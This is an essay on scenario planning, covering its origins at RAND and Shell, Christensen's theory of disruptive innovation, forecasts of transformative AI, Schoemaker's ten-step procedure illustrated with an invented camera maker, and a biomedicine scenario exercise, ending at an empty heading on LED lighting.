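# Scenario planning for disruptive technology and advanced AI

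## Scenarios, forecasts and disruptive technology

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions about an uncertain future. Its users write several contrasting, internally consistent accounts of how the world could develop over the coming years or decades, then test their plans against all of them. Planners in the United States and France developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s. Governments and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI).

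Scenario planning addresses a weakness in forecasting from past data, which tends to fail when a good forecast would be most useful. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, noted that leading American economic forecasters did well for more than half of the period from 1970 but went badly wrong four times, each time at a turn in growth or inflation. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was for 2.1 percent growth over the next year, but output fell by 1.8 percent.

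New technology makes forecasting even harder. The trade publication *Disk/Trend Report* forecast sales of each new type of computer disk drive using the same interviews, trend analysis and economic modelling. Its forecasts of the first four years' shipments were within 8 percent of the true figure for two drives sold to existing kinds of customer. The errors were 35, 265 and 550 percent for three smaller drives that opened new markets, because there were no past sales in those markets to extrapolate.

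### Two different tools

A forecast is a statement of what will happen or by when, ideally with a probability. According to *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity*, Erich Jantsch, an early writer on technological forecasting, described a forecast in 1967 as a probabilistic statement made with relatively high confidence. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could unfold, and is usually one of a set. Matthew Spaniol and Nicholas Rowland reviewed the literature in *Defining scenario* (2018) and found fairly wide agreement on what the word means, although writers on the subject often complain that there is none. Under the shared definition, a scenario is a plausible story about the future and the outside forces at work in it, and the others in its set are meaningful alternatives to it.

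Planners build a set of scenarios from trends and key uncertainties. A trend is a development they expect to continue in every scenario. A key uncertainty is a question whose answer matters greatly but cannot yet be known, and each scenario assumes a different answer. The most reliable trends are what Wack called "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to arrive. His example was monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, observers can predict that high water will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. Whether the embankments at Benares will hold is a key uncertainty.

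An example shows how scenarios and forecasts differ in use. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, describe a new plant that would be a brilliant investment if demand grows and a foolish one in a recession, and suggest building it in stages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full plant earns $100 million in a boom and loses $80 million in a recession, while the staged plant earns $60 million or loses $10 million. Writing out the two scenarios shows managers what they could lose and points to the staged plant as the robust strategy, meaning one that does acceptably well in every scenario considered. A forecast adds the probability of a boom, *p*. On average, in millions of dollars, the full plant is worth 100*p* − 80(1 − *p*) and the staged plant 60*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which are equal when *p* is about 0.64. Managers with a trustworthy forecast of 0.8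 should therefore build the full plant, while those whose forecasters cannot tell 0.5 from 0.8 have good reason to build in stages.

Forecasts without scenarios also have a weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, notes that a decision-maker who is told that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening learns little about whether a given action would change that chance.

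### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, is usually credited with inventing the method. In the 1950s he wrote studies for the American military as stories, as if written by people living in the future, and called them scenarios. Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a form of the practice in France at the same time, according to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history based on interviews with nearly all the surviving veterans of Shell's scenario work. The Americans came to attach probabilities to outcomes, while the French asked what should happen.

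Shell turned to scenarios after a disappointing experience with a computer planning system, the Unified Planning Machinery. Introduced in 1965, the system planned the whole chain from oil well to filling station six years ahead and assumed that business would keep growing as usual. In the same year, Ted Newland, a company veteran, began a small programme of long-term studies in London. Shell's studies of the year 2000 suggested that the oil market would change from a buyers' to a sellers' market, with abrupt changes in price. The planning system could not account for such changes because it assumed steady growth.

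Pierre Wack, then at Shell's French subsidiary, had been trying out Kahn's approach. He built four scenarios from two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market. They were of little use because each suggested an obvious response, and the responses conflicted. Shell produced its first formal set of scenarios in 1971. In one of the four, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take in 1975. Senior managers found the set reasonable but could not see what to do with it either.

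For the 1972 set, the planners, who now included Wack in London, studied the producing countries one by one. They asked how much oil each had and how much money it could usefully spend, and found that no country had both large reserves and a use for all the revenue. Those with the largest reserves would therefore have little reason to pump as much as the importers wanted. In one family of scenarios, this led to a supply crisis and much higher prices by the end of 1975. A second family assumed that enough oil would somehow be available, to show how much would have to go right. The planners nicknamed one of these scenarios "three miracles" because it required huge new discoveries everywhere at once, producers content to drain their reserves for money they could not spend, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Shell's explorers gave each oil province about a 30 percent chance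 of yielding the necessary reserves. If three such provinces were independent, the chance that all three would do so was 0.3³, or less than 3 percent.

The oil shock arrived in the autumn of 1973, earlier than the scenarios had projected. Wack recalled that by then no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis say the company ignored the first project because a small group of central planners in London had done the work without involving enough of the top leaders. Wack blamed the design, saying his team had written a good document that left managers' view of the oil market largely unchanged. The two explanations are compatible, since Wack also held that scenarios have no effect unless top and middle managers take part. The scenarios did foresee the crisis to within about two years, but the popular story that they let Shell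 prepare for it overstates how much the company prepared.

The most famous success of scenario planning rested on a confident forecast, which fits poorly with the usual description of the method. In the 1973 scenarios, months before the embargo, Wack's team told Shell's managers that a steep rise in the oil price was coming. The planners had worked this out from the interests of the oil producers and treated it as predetermined. They left open only the timing and size of the rise and the reactions to it. Two "phantom" scenarios delayed the shock by five and by fifteen years, so that Shell could measure how much it would regret having prepared too early. This is a single case, and the accounts of it come from insiders. Wack directed the work, and Wilkinson and Kupers are both former Shell employees.

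Techniques then multiplied so much that *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) repeats another writer's phrase, "methodological chaos". Most belong to one of three schools. Intuitive logics, the school associated with Shell, is mainly qualitative. Shell's planners insisted on plausibility and usually gave no probabilities. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) treats intuitive logics as the standard method today. Probabilistic modified trends, which also began at RAND, is quantitative. Its practitioners extrapolate a historical trend and then adjust it for events that could change it. In cross-impact analysis, the more elaborate version, they also estimate how one event would alter the probability of another. For example,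 if a carbon tax has a 50 percent chance of passing, and cheap batteries have a 60 percent chance with the tax and 20 percent without it, the overall chance of cheap batteries is 40 percent. La Prospective, the French school of Berger and later Michel Godet, grew out of dissatisfaction with predictions from quantitative models, according to *The field of scenarios*. Berger meant its pictures of desirable futures to guide public policy.

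### Disruptive technology

Paul Schoemaker of the Wharton School opened *Scenario Planning* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1995) with an example of experts misjudging a technology. When Brigadier General Billy Mitchell proposed that aircraft could sink battleships with bombs, the American secretary of war offered to stand on a battleship's bridge while Mitchell tried. Schoemaker thought his contemporaries were no better able to judge new developments, and his list of these already included artificial intelligence.

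In the same decade, Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School offered an explanation for one common form of this mistake. A disruptive technology, in his sense, at first seems inferior or marginal to existing customers but later displaces established products or firms. A sustaining innovation, by contrast, improves a product in ways its main customers already value. In the disk-drive industry, established firms generally led when an innovation gave customers more capacity. When the new drive was smaller, lighter and more rugged but no better on the usual measures, newcomers led and the established firms languished or failed.

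*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) argues that disruption is possible because products tend to improve faster than customers' needs grow. Leading firms end up selling more performance than the bottom of the market can use, which leaves room for a simpler, cheaper product that then improves too. The established firms could often build this product themselves, but their best customers do not want it and its margins are low, so their normal budgeting procedures leave it underfunded. Size adds to the problem, because a company with $4 billion in revenue that wants to grow by 20 percent in a year needs $800 million in new sales, and no emerging market is that big at the start. Apple's Newton, a hand-held computer released in 1993, sold 140,000 units in its first two years, over three times what the Apple II had sold in the same period after its launch, but it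 was considered a failure because it brought in only about 1 percent of Apple's revenue.

The newcomer can gain its foothold at the low end of an existing market, as discount stores did, or among people who previously bought nothing. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) gives the example of Netflix. In 1997 the video-rental chain Blockbuster had little reason to fear it, because a film that took days to arrive by post was no substitute for one rented on impulse. Streaming later brought Netflix to Blockbuster's main customers, and Blockbuster responded too late. Even a dramatic breakthrough need not be disruptive in this sense. The paper argues that Uber did not disrupt the taxi trade, because it began by offering a better service to people who already took taxis.

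How often the full pattern occurs is disputed. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh took 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor had offered as examples and asked at least one expert on each whether four elements of the theory were present. Only seven cases, or 9 percent, had all four. In 78 percent, the established firms had not improved their products beyond what customers needed, and in 38 percent, the disruption had not left those firms floundering. These are judgments by one or a few people per case, and some may be mistaken, but individual errors are unlikely to explain why so few cases fit. Christensen's predictions also had mixed results. He and a co-author warned drive makers who stuck with the 2.5-inch format that 1.8-inch drives would displace them, but the 2.5-inch drive survived and the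 1.8-inch drive is no longer made. The theory is a good source of hypotheses about why a capable organisation might overlook something, but it has a weak record of predicting which technology will win.

### Transformative AI

Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher on AI forecasting, defined transformative AI in 2019 as any set of AI technologies that could dramatically reshape social structures or the quality of life of social groups. Because the definition is based on consequences, AI can meet it without matching humans at everything. Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone then proposed three levels of transformation in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They assumed that the AI boom would continue rather than end in a slump like the two earlier "AI winters", and so far it has continued.

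Some of this fits Christensen's pattern. Early text and image generators did worse work than a competent professional, but they cost very little and attracted many users who would otherwise have hired nobody. His later point that a technology disrupts some firms and sustains others also applies. The internet helped catalogue retailers, who already sold at a distance, and hurt shops. AI may similarly strengthen a software company that sells its existing customers a better product and undermine a consultancy that bills by the hour.

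AI differs from the pattern in other ways. Christensen's disrupter is a smaller company with fewer resources than the firms it challenges, a description that fits Google poorly. AI can also become transformative by being better from the start, without first serving the bottom of the market. And his theory considers one industry at a time and assumes the rest of the economy is fairly stable. A firm that loses its cheapest customers can retreat to more demanding ones, and its workers can look for jobs in other trades. If AI improves at law, programming and medical diagnosis in the same few years, firms and workers will both have fewer alternatives. Christensen's remedy, a small separate unit that pursues the new technology, may save a company, but a government has no equivalent for a labour market.

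The other difference is that AI may speed up its own development. AI systems that write code and run experiments contribute to the research behind their successors, which disk drives did not do. Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI accelerates AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. This feedback also makes expert forecasts harder to interpret. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey by Gruetzemacher and others, raises the possibility that specialists in narrow systems can estimate when the technologies needed for an extreme outcome will arrive without considering AI that takes part in research, or a state effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The survey therefore collected separate forecasts for five scenarios of transformative AI. Forecasts for the less extreme scenarios were the earliest and least uncertain.

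Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depend heavily on which milestone is being forecast, and they change between surveys. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. For the full automation of labour it was 2116, down from 2164. The two dates are 69 years apart, though many readers would take the events to be nearly the same. Gruetzemacher rejects dates alone as the output of AI forecasting and proposes a framework that combines forecasts with scenarios. Sarma and colleagues recommend that policymakers use forecasts to structure scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

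## Schoemaker's procedure for disruptive technologies

Christensen's theory suggests why a capable company might overlook a new technology, and Schoemaker worked on how its managers could notice it. His 1995 article in MIT Sloan Management Review set out a ten-step procedure for building scenarios and applied it to Interpublic, an advertising group, and Anglo American, a South African mining company. More than twenty years later, the article was among the fifty most popular on the journal's website, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Create Your Company's Future*, and had over 1,600 citations. In 2000, Schoemaker and V. Michael Mavaddat adapted the procedure in "Scenario Planning for Disruptive Technologies", a chapter of the book *Wharton on Managing Emerging Technologies*.

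### The ten steps

Suppose a company that makes film cameras is planning in 2000, when digital cameras are on sale but cost more and take poorer pictures.

The planners first decide which products and countries to cover and how many years ahead to look. The camera maker chooses consumer cameras over the next ten years. Looking back over the same length of time helps the planners judge how much can change. Schoemaker warned in his notes to the MIT Sloan Management Review article that this can backfire, because people focus too much on old trends and see the past as more predictable than it was. He still recommended it because most companies plan for less turmoil than they have recently experienced.

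The second step is to list the stakeholders, meaning everyone who will influence the outcome or be affected by it, and to ask what each wants. Here they include shops that develop film, film manufacturers, electronics companies that make digital image sensors, and mobile phone makers. The third step is to list the trends. Computer chips are getting cheaper, and more people have an internet connection and a mobile phone. If the planners disagree about whether a trend will continue, they move it to the list of uncertainties.

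The fourth step is to choose the key uncertainties. The camera maker settles on three questions, each with two possible answers:

- Will an affordable digital camera take pictures as good as film by 2005?
- Will people go on printing their pictures, or mostly look at them on screens?
- Will the camera remain a separate device, or become part of the phone?

In the fifth step, the planners combine the answers into initial themes for the scenarios. A quick way is to put all the good outcomes into one scenario and all the bad ones into another. Listing every combination is more thorough. Three questions with two possible answers each give eight combinations.

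The sixth step is to check that each combination is consistent and plausible. The trends must be compatible over the whole period, and the answers must be able to occur together. Full employment with no inflation, for example, would fail this test. The planners also look for powerful stakeholders in a position they dislike and could change, because those stakeholders would act and turn the scenario into a different one. The camera maker's planners reject three combinations.

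| Digital quality by 2005 | Pictures viewed on | Device | Planners' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than film | Paper | Separate camera | "Film holds on" |
| Worse than film | Screens | Separate camera | Inconsistent: film pictures need developing and scanning first |
| Worse than film | Paper | Phone | Inconsistent: phone pictures would be too poor to print |
| Worse than film | Screens | Phone | Inconsistent: buyers would not give up film for worse pictures |
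| As good as film | Paper | Separate camera | "Digital cameras" |
| As good as film | Screens | Separate camera | "Digital cameras" |
| As good as film | Paper | Phone | "Phones take over" |
| As good as film | Screens | Phone | "Phones take over" |

The planners reduce the five remaining combinations to three scenarios by merging those that differ only in whether people print their pictures. They do this because the company sells cameras; a maker of film or photographic paper would have to keep them apart. The stakeholder test then changes the "Digital cameras" scenario. Film manufacturers would lose most of their business in it, so the planners assume that these companies start selling digital cameras themselves, which leads to a crowded market with thin profits.

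Schoemaker's seventh step turns the themes into "learning scenarios", which are for study, not yet for decisions. Each gets a name and a storyline, and writing them exposes what the planners do not know. In the eighth step, the planners research those gaps. The camera maker might ask how much battery power an image sensor uses and whether a phone network could carry a picture. In the ninth step, the planners build quantitative models where they can, which helps them catch storylines with inconsistent numbers. Schoemaker had earlier connected scenarios to Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs. The tenth step produces the final scenarios, which the company uses to test its strategies. Planners may have to repeat earlier steps several times before they reach these final scenarios.

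### Adapting the steps to new technology

The 2000 chapter keeps most of this. *Chapter 10* (2009), an MBA student's summary, lists three difficulties that emerging technologies make worse: uncertainty, complexity and "paradigm shift", a change in the basic rules of an industry. In the revised steps, planners study social, technological, economic, environmental and political forces before they list trends. They build the scenarios from a grid of the two most important uncertainties and use role play to work out how stakeholders would react. Finally, they re-estimate the range of each uncertainty within each scenario. The camera maker, for instance, would estimate how cheap sensors could become with and without phone companies buying them by the million.

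The choice of the two uncertainties for a scenario grid matters a great deal. *Wharton Chapter 10* (2008) describes another student who applied the ten steps to a company hoping to sell personal aircraft as a replacement for cars. The two uncertainties were government regulation and the supply of places to park and service the aircraft. Because favourable rules would encourage people to build the facilities, the two outcomes tended to go together. The exercise therefore filled only two of the grid's four boxes, with one scenario in which everything went well and one in which everything went badly. Two independent uncertainties would have produced a more varied set.

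The chapter's example was the newspaper industry, particularly Knight-Ridder, a large American chain that had to decide which electronic technologies to back. AJR's *The Newspaper Business*, a magazine column, reported that the company had closed a laboratory for flat-panel displays because they would take too long to develop, but was already spending about $10 million a year on online services and other electronic products. The columnist wrote that economics heavily favoured newsprint and that no new medium had ever eliminated an old one. Knight Ridder decided to liquidate in March 2006 because of declining profit margins, according to Information Today's *Newspapers in Transition, Part 2* (2006).

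The company had identified both of the technologies on which people would later read the news, but it had trouble earning income. Readers expected to pay nothing online, and free sites such as Craigslist were taking the classified advertisements that had paid for much of the reporting. Scenarios that varied only the technology would have missed this, so the uncertainties need to include who will pay as well as what the product will be.

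Schoemaker and Mavaddat also recommended "surrogate crises", imagined emergencies that managers work through as if they were real, to find out how they would respond before mistakes can do real harm. *Wharton Chapter 10* (2009), another student summary, adds that the exercise lets senior managers see how their subordinates are likely to react. The camera maker could hand its managers a mock letter, dated 2004, in which its largest retailer cancels all orders for film cameras. Sales staff might offer a discount, the finance department might want to close a factory, and the engineers might then admit that the company's digital model is two years from being ready. Schoemaker and Phadnis use the same term for scenarios in general, which they think can supply some of the urgency of a real crisis without the damage.

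### A robust strategy and a strategic option

The camera maker can now test its plans against its three scenarios. A new factory that makes only film cameras pays off in "Film holds on" and loses money in the other two. Developing better lenses and autofocus is a robust strategy because film and digital cameras both need them, and even if phones take over, enthusiasts will keep buying good cameras in smaller numbers. Schoemaker and Phadnis advise companies to commit firmly to "no regret" moves, which make sense in every scenario.

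For everything else, they recommend strategic options, which are small investments now that keep open the choice of larger ones later. The camera maker could pay $5 million for a joint project with a phone company to design miniature lenses, which would let it build a factory for phone cameras in a few years. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that phones take over with probability *p*, and that the factory would gain $60 million if they do and lose $70 million if they do not.

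Building the factory now is worth 60*p* − 70(1 − *p*) on average, in millions of dollars, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.54. Paying for the joint project, and building the factory only if phones take over, is worth 60*p* − 5 on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.08. If *p* is 0.2, building now loses an average of $44 million and the option gains $7 million. The company's forecasters therefore have a much easier task with this option, because they need to know only whether the chance is better than about one in twelve.

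This calculation assumes that the company recognises the phone scenario in time and loses nothing by waiting, in which case building at once is better only if *p* is above 0.93. If waiting would let a rival take half of the gain, the option is worth only 30*p* − 5, and building at once is better when *p* is above 0.65. Han Smit and a co-author developed a method for weighing the benefit of staying flexible against the benefit of moving before a competitor. Their "option games", which Chermack and colleagues describe, combine scenarios with option valuation and game theory. The two applied the method to an airport that could expand in stages and to a mining company considering an acquisition. Some investments cannot be divided. Schoemaker and Phadnis give the example of a semiconductor plant costing over $10 billion, for which scenarios can only make the risks clearer.

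Companies can also use options as an excuse for doing too little. Knowledge at Wharton's summary of the book edited by Day and Schoemaker cites a study of 27 established firms that faced a threatening technology. Four entered the new market aggressively and three stayed out. Most made a modest start, which gave newcomers time to secure a strong position. In another study, 8 of 21 established firms that had entered such markets later withdrew, and most of those returned only after outsiders had shown that the product would sell. Day and Schoemaker accept that some small investments are well-considered options but think many come from timidity. They recommend tying further spending to defined milestones and moving quickly once the company reaches them.

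### Weak signals and the strategic radar

A strategic option is valuable only if the company notices when to use it. Schoemaker and Mavaddat therefore listed failing to track scenarios with signposts as a common mistake in scenario planning. The other mistakes they listed were weak support from top management, too narrow a range of contributors, and scenarios that led to no new strategic options.

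The earliest evidence usually consists of weak signals. *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios* (Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire, 2017) describes a weak signal as an ambiguous and seemingly unimportant trend that could have a large effect on an organisation. It becomes an early warning only when somebody interprets it correctly. In 2013, Schoemaker, George Day and Scott Snyder proposed that organisations collect such signals with a "strategic radar", a regular search of the outside world guided by a set of scenarios. According to a summary by Futurescreening (2014), they concluded that few organisations had learned to do this.

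Their main example is the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American armed forces with goods other than weapons. Once a quarter, 15 experts judged the relevance of about 100 signals, roughly 20 in each of five categories. They then debated the 20 or 30 most relevant signals with managers. Schoemaker and Phadnis report that the radar picked up a slowdown in the commercial use of radio-frequency identification, which uses small radio tags to track goods. This allowed the agency to adjust its logistics plans sooner.

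This is one success, reported without a count of the signals the radar missed or the false alarms it raised. The account also comes from people with an interest in the method. In 2004, SAM Daily carried a notice that the agency intended to hire Decision Strategies International, a consulting firm Schoemaker had founded, for scenario planning. The agency planned to hire the firm without competing bids because it knew of no other company that could do the work.

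Picking out the important signals is hard even for good experts. Suppose that 2 of the 100 signals in a quarter matter, and that the experts keep 80 percent of the important signals and discard 80 percent of the rest. On average, they will keep 1.6 important signals and 19.6 unimportant ones. The shortlist will have about 21 signals, close to the agency's actual number, and more than nine in ten of them will be noise. Most of the sorting will still have to happen in the debate with managers.

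Managers may also interpret a signal to fit what they already believe. On 7 December 1941, a submarine captain returning to Pearl Harbor heard muffled explosions and assumed that workers were blasting a new road to Honolulu. Rowe and colleagues add that people tend to keep information that supports their beliefs, and that the staff who do the scanning are often too junior to know what worries senior managers. They also question the advice to pay more attention to the edges of a business, because looking harder there means looking less elsewhere.

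### Taboos and resistance

Organisations sometimes fail to act on a signal even when their people have interpreted it correctly. In *Taboo Scenarios* (2012), Schoemaker and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist best known for his research on forecasting, argue that even organisations that pride themselves on being open-minded put unspoken limits on what their members can say and think. An account of their work, Wharton@Work's *Taboo Scenarios* (2011), gives two examples where there was plenty of evidence but little willingness to confront it: the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had collected data on failing O-ring seals, and the collapse of subprime mortgages.

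Scenarios can help people raise unwelcome ideas because nobody has to endorse them. An engineer who says that the company's main product will be worthless in ten years sounds disloyal, but can contribute the same idea to one of three scenarios. Schoemaker advised leaders to present scenarios as tentative hypotheses, to voice unpopular views themselves and to remind staff of past taboos that somebody should have broken sooner. This makes discussion safer, but it does not oblige leaders to accept the result.

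Chermack and colleagues summarise a well-documented case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, drawing on a study co-written by a NASA veteran of more than thirty years. In 2005 the center's new director asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the center became an "integrator" connecting NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, based on the traditional question of where NASA would fly next. SpaceX carried NASA astronauts to the International Space Station in 2020, within the period the strategy was meant to cover.

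People at the center still began to use the vocabulary of the rejected scenarios, and the center later formed alliances with industry and appointed a chief technologist. The study credits the scenarios with starting these changes, but that is hard to establish from one organisation, especially since private spaceflight was growing in the same years and would have pushed the center in the same direction.

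Schoemaker and Phadnis have seen milder forms of resistance. At an American transport company, managers held lively discussions about electric trucks but were reluctant to present their scenarios to top executives. One engineer explained that his colleagues were used to arguing from data and that the scenarios might seem like fiction. At a city water utility, operational managers did not know what to do with the scenarios they received. When someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few people wanted to take part.

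They conclude from such cases that scenario planning seldom works on its own, and they propose a framework with six elements. The three core practices are building multiple scenarios, choosing adaptive strategies and monitoring the outside world. The other three elements, organisational agility, good decision-making and strong leadership, connect these practices to daily business. During the port congestion of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, agile companies chartered their own ships to less crowded ports or found suppliers in Mexico, although most had not expected the disruption.

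Their most detailed success story is a chemical producer they call Alchemy. Around 2011, it built four scenarios for its Asia-Pacific supply chain, drawing on interviews with its leaders and more than 200 documents. The supply-chain heads of 18 business units took part. By mid-2014, projects that suited most of the scenarios had advanced smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one. The scenarios evidently influenced what Alchemy did, but whether it did better than it would have with ordinary planning is unknown, because there is no similar company to compare it with.

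The framework is sensible but difficult to test. A well-led company that makes sound decisions and adapts quickly would probably cope well with change even if it had never written a scenario. Companies can also produce scenarios and ignore them. Chermack and colleagues describe a review of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 major Australian companies. Most of the companies gave few details of how they had built the scenarios or used them in strategy, and the review found that many treated the work as a "box-ticking" exercise.

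### Catching a real break

Scenarios do little to help even a well-run company if they leave out the change that matters. Rowe and colleagues describe several ways this happens. The people who write scenarios draw on their most recent experiences, so the results can be easy to imagine and unsurprising. Managers may then wait for one of the listed futures to arrive and be slower to recognise anything else, a criticism Rowe and colleagues take from the management scholar Henry Mintzberg. Scenario planning then narrows the view it was meant to broaden. Schoemaker was aware of the danger, and his 1995 notes give reasons to expect people to underestimate change, including overconfidence and a tendency to start from the present and adjust too little. In his own experiments, asking people to explain extreme outcomes could make them more confident in a narrow range.

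A small set of scenarios also covers very few of the possibilities. Ten uncertainties with two possible outcomes each produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A grid built from two of the uncertainties has four boxes of 256 combinations each, and the planners write a story about one combination in each box. In practice, they fill in the other eight outcomes with whatever seems natural at the time, often without examining those assumptions. If the actual disruption involves one of those eight uncertainties, all four scenarios may be wrong in the same way.

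The consistency check is meant to remove impossible futures, but it can make this worse by also removing disruptive ones, which look inconsistent to anyone who judges a product by existing customers' standards. In the illustration, the camera maker's planners rejected a future in which phone pictures were worse than film but people viewed them on screens and used them anyway, because the planners thought nobody would accept worse pictures. Christensen's theory describes buyers who accept such trade-offs. Early camera phones took poor pictures, but people carried them all day and could send the pictures to friends. Planners could reduce the risk by rejecting only combinations that are logically or physically impossible and keeping those that merely seem commercially foolish.

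The illustration also makes the method look easier than it would be in practice, because it was written with hindsight about phones. A camera maker in 2000 might never have listed them. Even with the right three scenarios, managers could have mistakenly treated "Digital cameras" and "Phones take over" as alternatives. Digital cameras replaced film in the 2000s, and phones then took most of the market for simple digital cameras. A company that saw the digital boom and decided it no longer needed its phone option would have dropped it a few years too early.

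Drew (2006), in *Building technology foresight*, combines scenarios with technology roadmaps, expert analysis and creative group work to find disruptive innovations early and map how they could develop. A technology roadmap sets out the technical advances that a product needs and when each might arrive. For a phone camera in 2000, it would include a low-power sensor, a lens a few millimetres deep, cheap memory and a faster network. The roadmap would show the camera maker which of these was holding the product back, and so which to watch. Drew reports that the combination works, but the evidence is a short illustrative case and examples from practice, so the method's advantage over ordinary scenario planning remains untested. A roadmap is also of limited use when the disruption comes from a change in what customers want.

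Rowe and colleagues propose reversing the usual order of the search. Planners first write a deliberately wide range of good and bad scenarios. For each, they ask what weak signals would already be visible if that future were beginning, and then look for those signals. This gives scanners something specific to find and counteracts the habit of noticing only what supports the official view, but it depends on the scenarios being wide enough. Schoemaker and Phadnis suggest also collecting the signals that fit none of the scenarios. Shell, the Pentagon and Mikhail Gorbachev failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989. A growing number of unexplained signals might at least have shown them that their scenarios needed revision.

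None of these remedies helps with a future that has left no evidence in the present, which Rowe and colleagues consider the deepest source of uncertainty. The only protection is a plan that does not depend on knowing what will go wrong. Schoemaker and Phadnis give the example of the rules for long flights by twin-engine aircraft, under which airlines give up the shortest route so that the aircraft is always within reach of an airport where it can land on one engine. The longer route uses more fuel on every flight, but it protects the passengers whatever causes an engine to fail.

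## Three exercises on biomedicine, LED lighting and commercial spaceflight

Three real exercises, on biomedicine, lighting and human spaceflight, test the method better than the invented camera maker does. The participants did not know how things would turn out, and enough time has passed to compare their thinking with what happened.

### Biomedicine

In 2006 Schoemaker led a project at the Wharton School on how far the biosciences would change medicine by 2020. The project published its findings as *Four Scenarios for 2020*. Schoemaker and Joyce Schoemaker reused the framework in their 2009 book *Chips, Clones, and Living Beyond 100* and extended the horizon to 2025.

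The key uncertainties in 2006 were how fast the technology would progress and how much society would support it. Scientists had finished sequencing the human genome three years earlier, but this had led to few treatments, and gene therapy was still recovering from the death of a teenage volunteer in a 1999 trial. President George W. Bush had restricted federal money for research on embryonic stem cells, because obtaining the cells destroys an embryo.

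The last column of the table lists a later development that resembles each of the four futures.

| Societal support | Technological progress | Resulting future | A development that resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Slow | Biomedicine stalls | Human cloning: many countries ban it, and nobody has shown that it works |
| High | Slow | The public waits for cures that do not come | Alzheimer's disease: after decades of well-funded research, the first drugs to slow it do so only modestly |
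| Low | Fast | Scientists can do more than society allows | Edited embryos: China imprisoned the scientist who announced the first edited babies in 2018 |
| High | Fast | New treatments spread widely | Gene editing for sickle-cell disease, which regulators first approved in 2023 |

All four scenarios came true, each in a different part of medicine. The set is therefore hard to fault but hard to use, because a drug company could have found evidence for whichever scenario it preferred. The grid works better for a single technology than for biomedicine as a whole. A company working on embryo editing faced different uncertainties from one working on Alzheimer's disease, and each could have learned something by placing its own product on the grid.

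*Scenarios up to 2025*, the chapter that presents the book's scenarios, concentrates on the two extremes, one in which both uncertainties work against biomedicine and one in which both work in its favour. It ends each with an analogy from another industry where a similar story has already played out. The extremes are meant to set the range within which the real future will fall. But support and progress rise and fall together in these two scenarios. If each is scored from 0 to 10, the extremes are at (0, 0) and (10, 10), and a reader who imagines futures "in between" will tend to think of (3, 3) or (6, 6). Embryo editing, with perhaps 8 for progress and 1 for support, is far from the line between the extremes. The two mixed scenarios cover it, but the chapter leaves them aside.

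A planner in 2022 could have defended calling biomedical progress either fast or slow, depending on the measure. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $10 million in 2006 and about $500 in 2022. If the cost had halved every two years, roughly the pace of improvement in computer chips, it would still have been about $40,000 in 2022. The number of treatments grew far more slowly, because a drug still has to go through years of clinical trials however cheaply its developers can sequence a genome.

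Vaccines based on messenger RNA (mRNA), which gives the body's cells instructions for making a protein, moved from one scenario to another. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines that December. Governments had ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. For about a year, the vaccines fit the scenario of fast progress and high support. But the Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in October 2023, before recovering slightly. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Support fell even though the technology had not become any worse. Some of the opposition came from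 the speed of the rollout and from vaccine mandates, so the technology's success helped to reduce support for it.

The two uncertainties also affect each other in less dramatic ways. The US National Intelligence Council's *Future of Biotech* (2021) still treated public acceptance as an open question. It suggested that accidents or public pressure could lead to restrictions, which would discourage people from entering the field, while international acceptance could bring in more funding. Low support would then slow the technology down. With stem cells, the technology changed the public debate. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, and a year later it did the same with human cells. Researchers could now do much of their work without embryos, which eased the moral dispute over using them.

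No single company commissioned the project, so there is no decision to trace to it. Its choice of uncertainties has held up well. A vaccine maker that had tracked public trust as carefully as laboratory results after 2006 would have been better prepared for 2025 than one that tracked only laboratory results. But nobody can score the scenarios as a forecast, because they carried no probabilities and all four are partly true.

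### LED lighting

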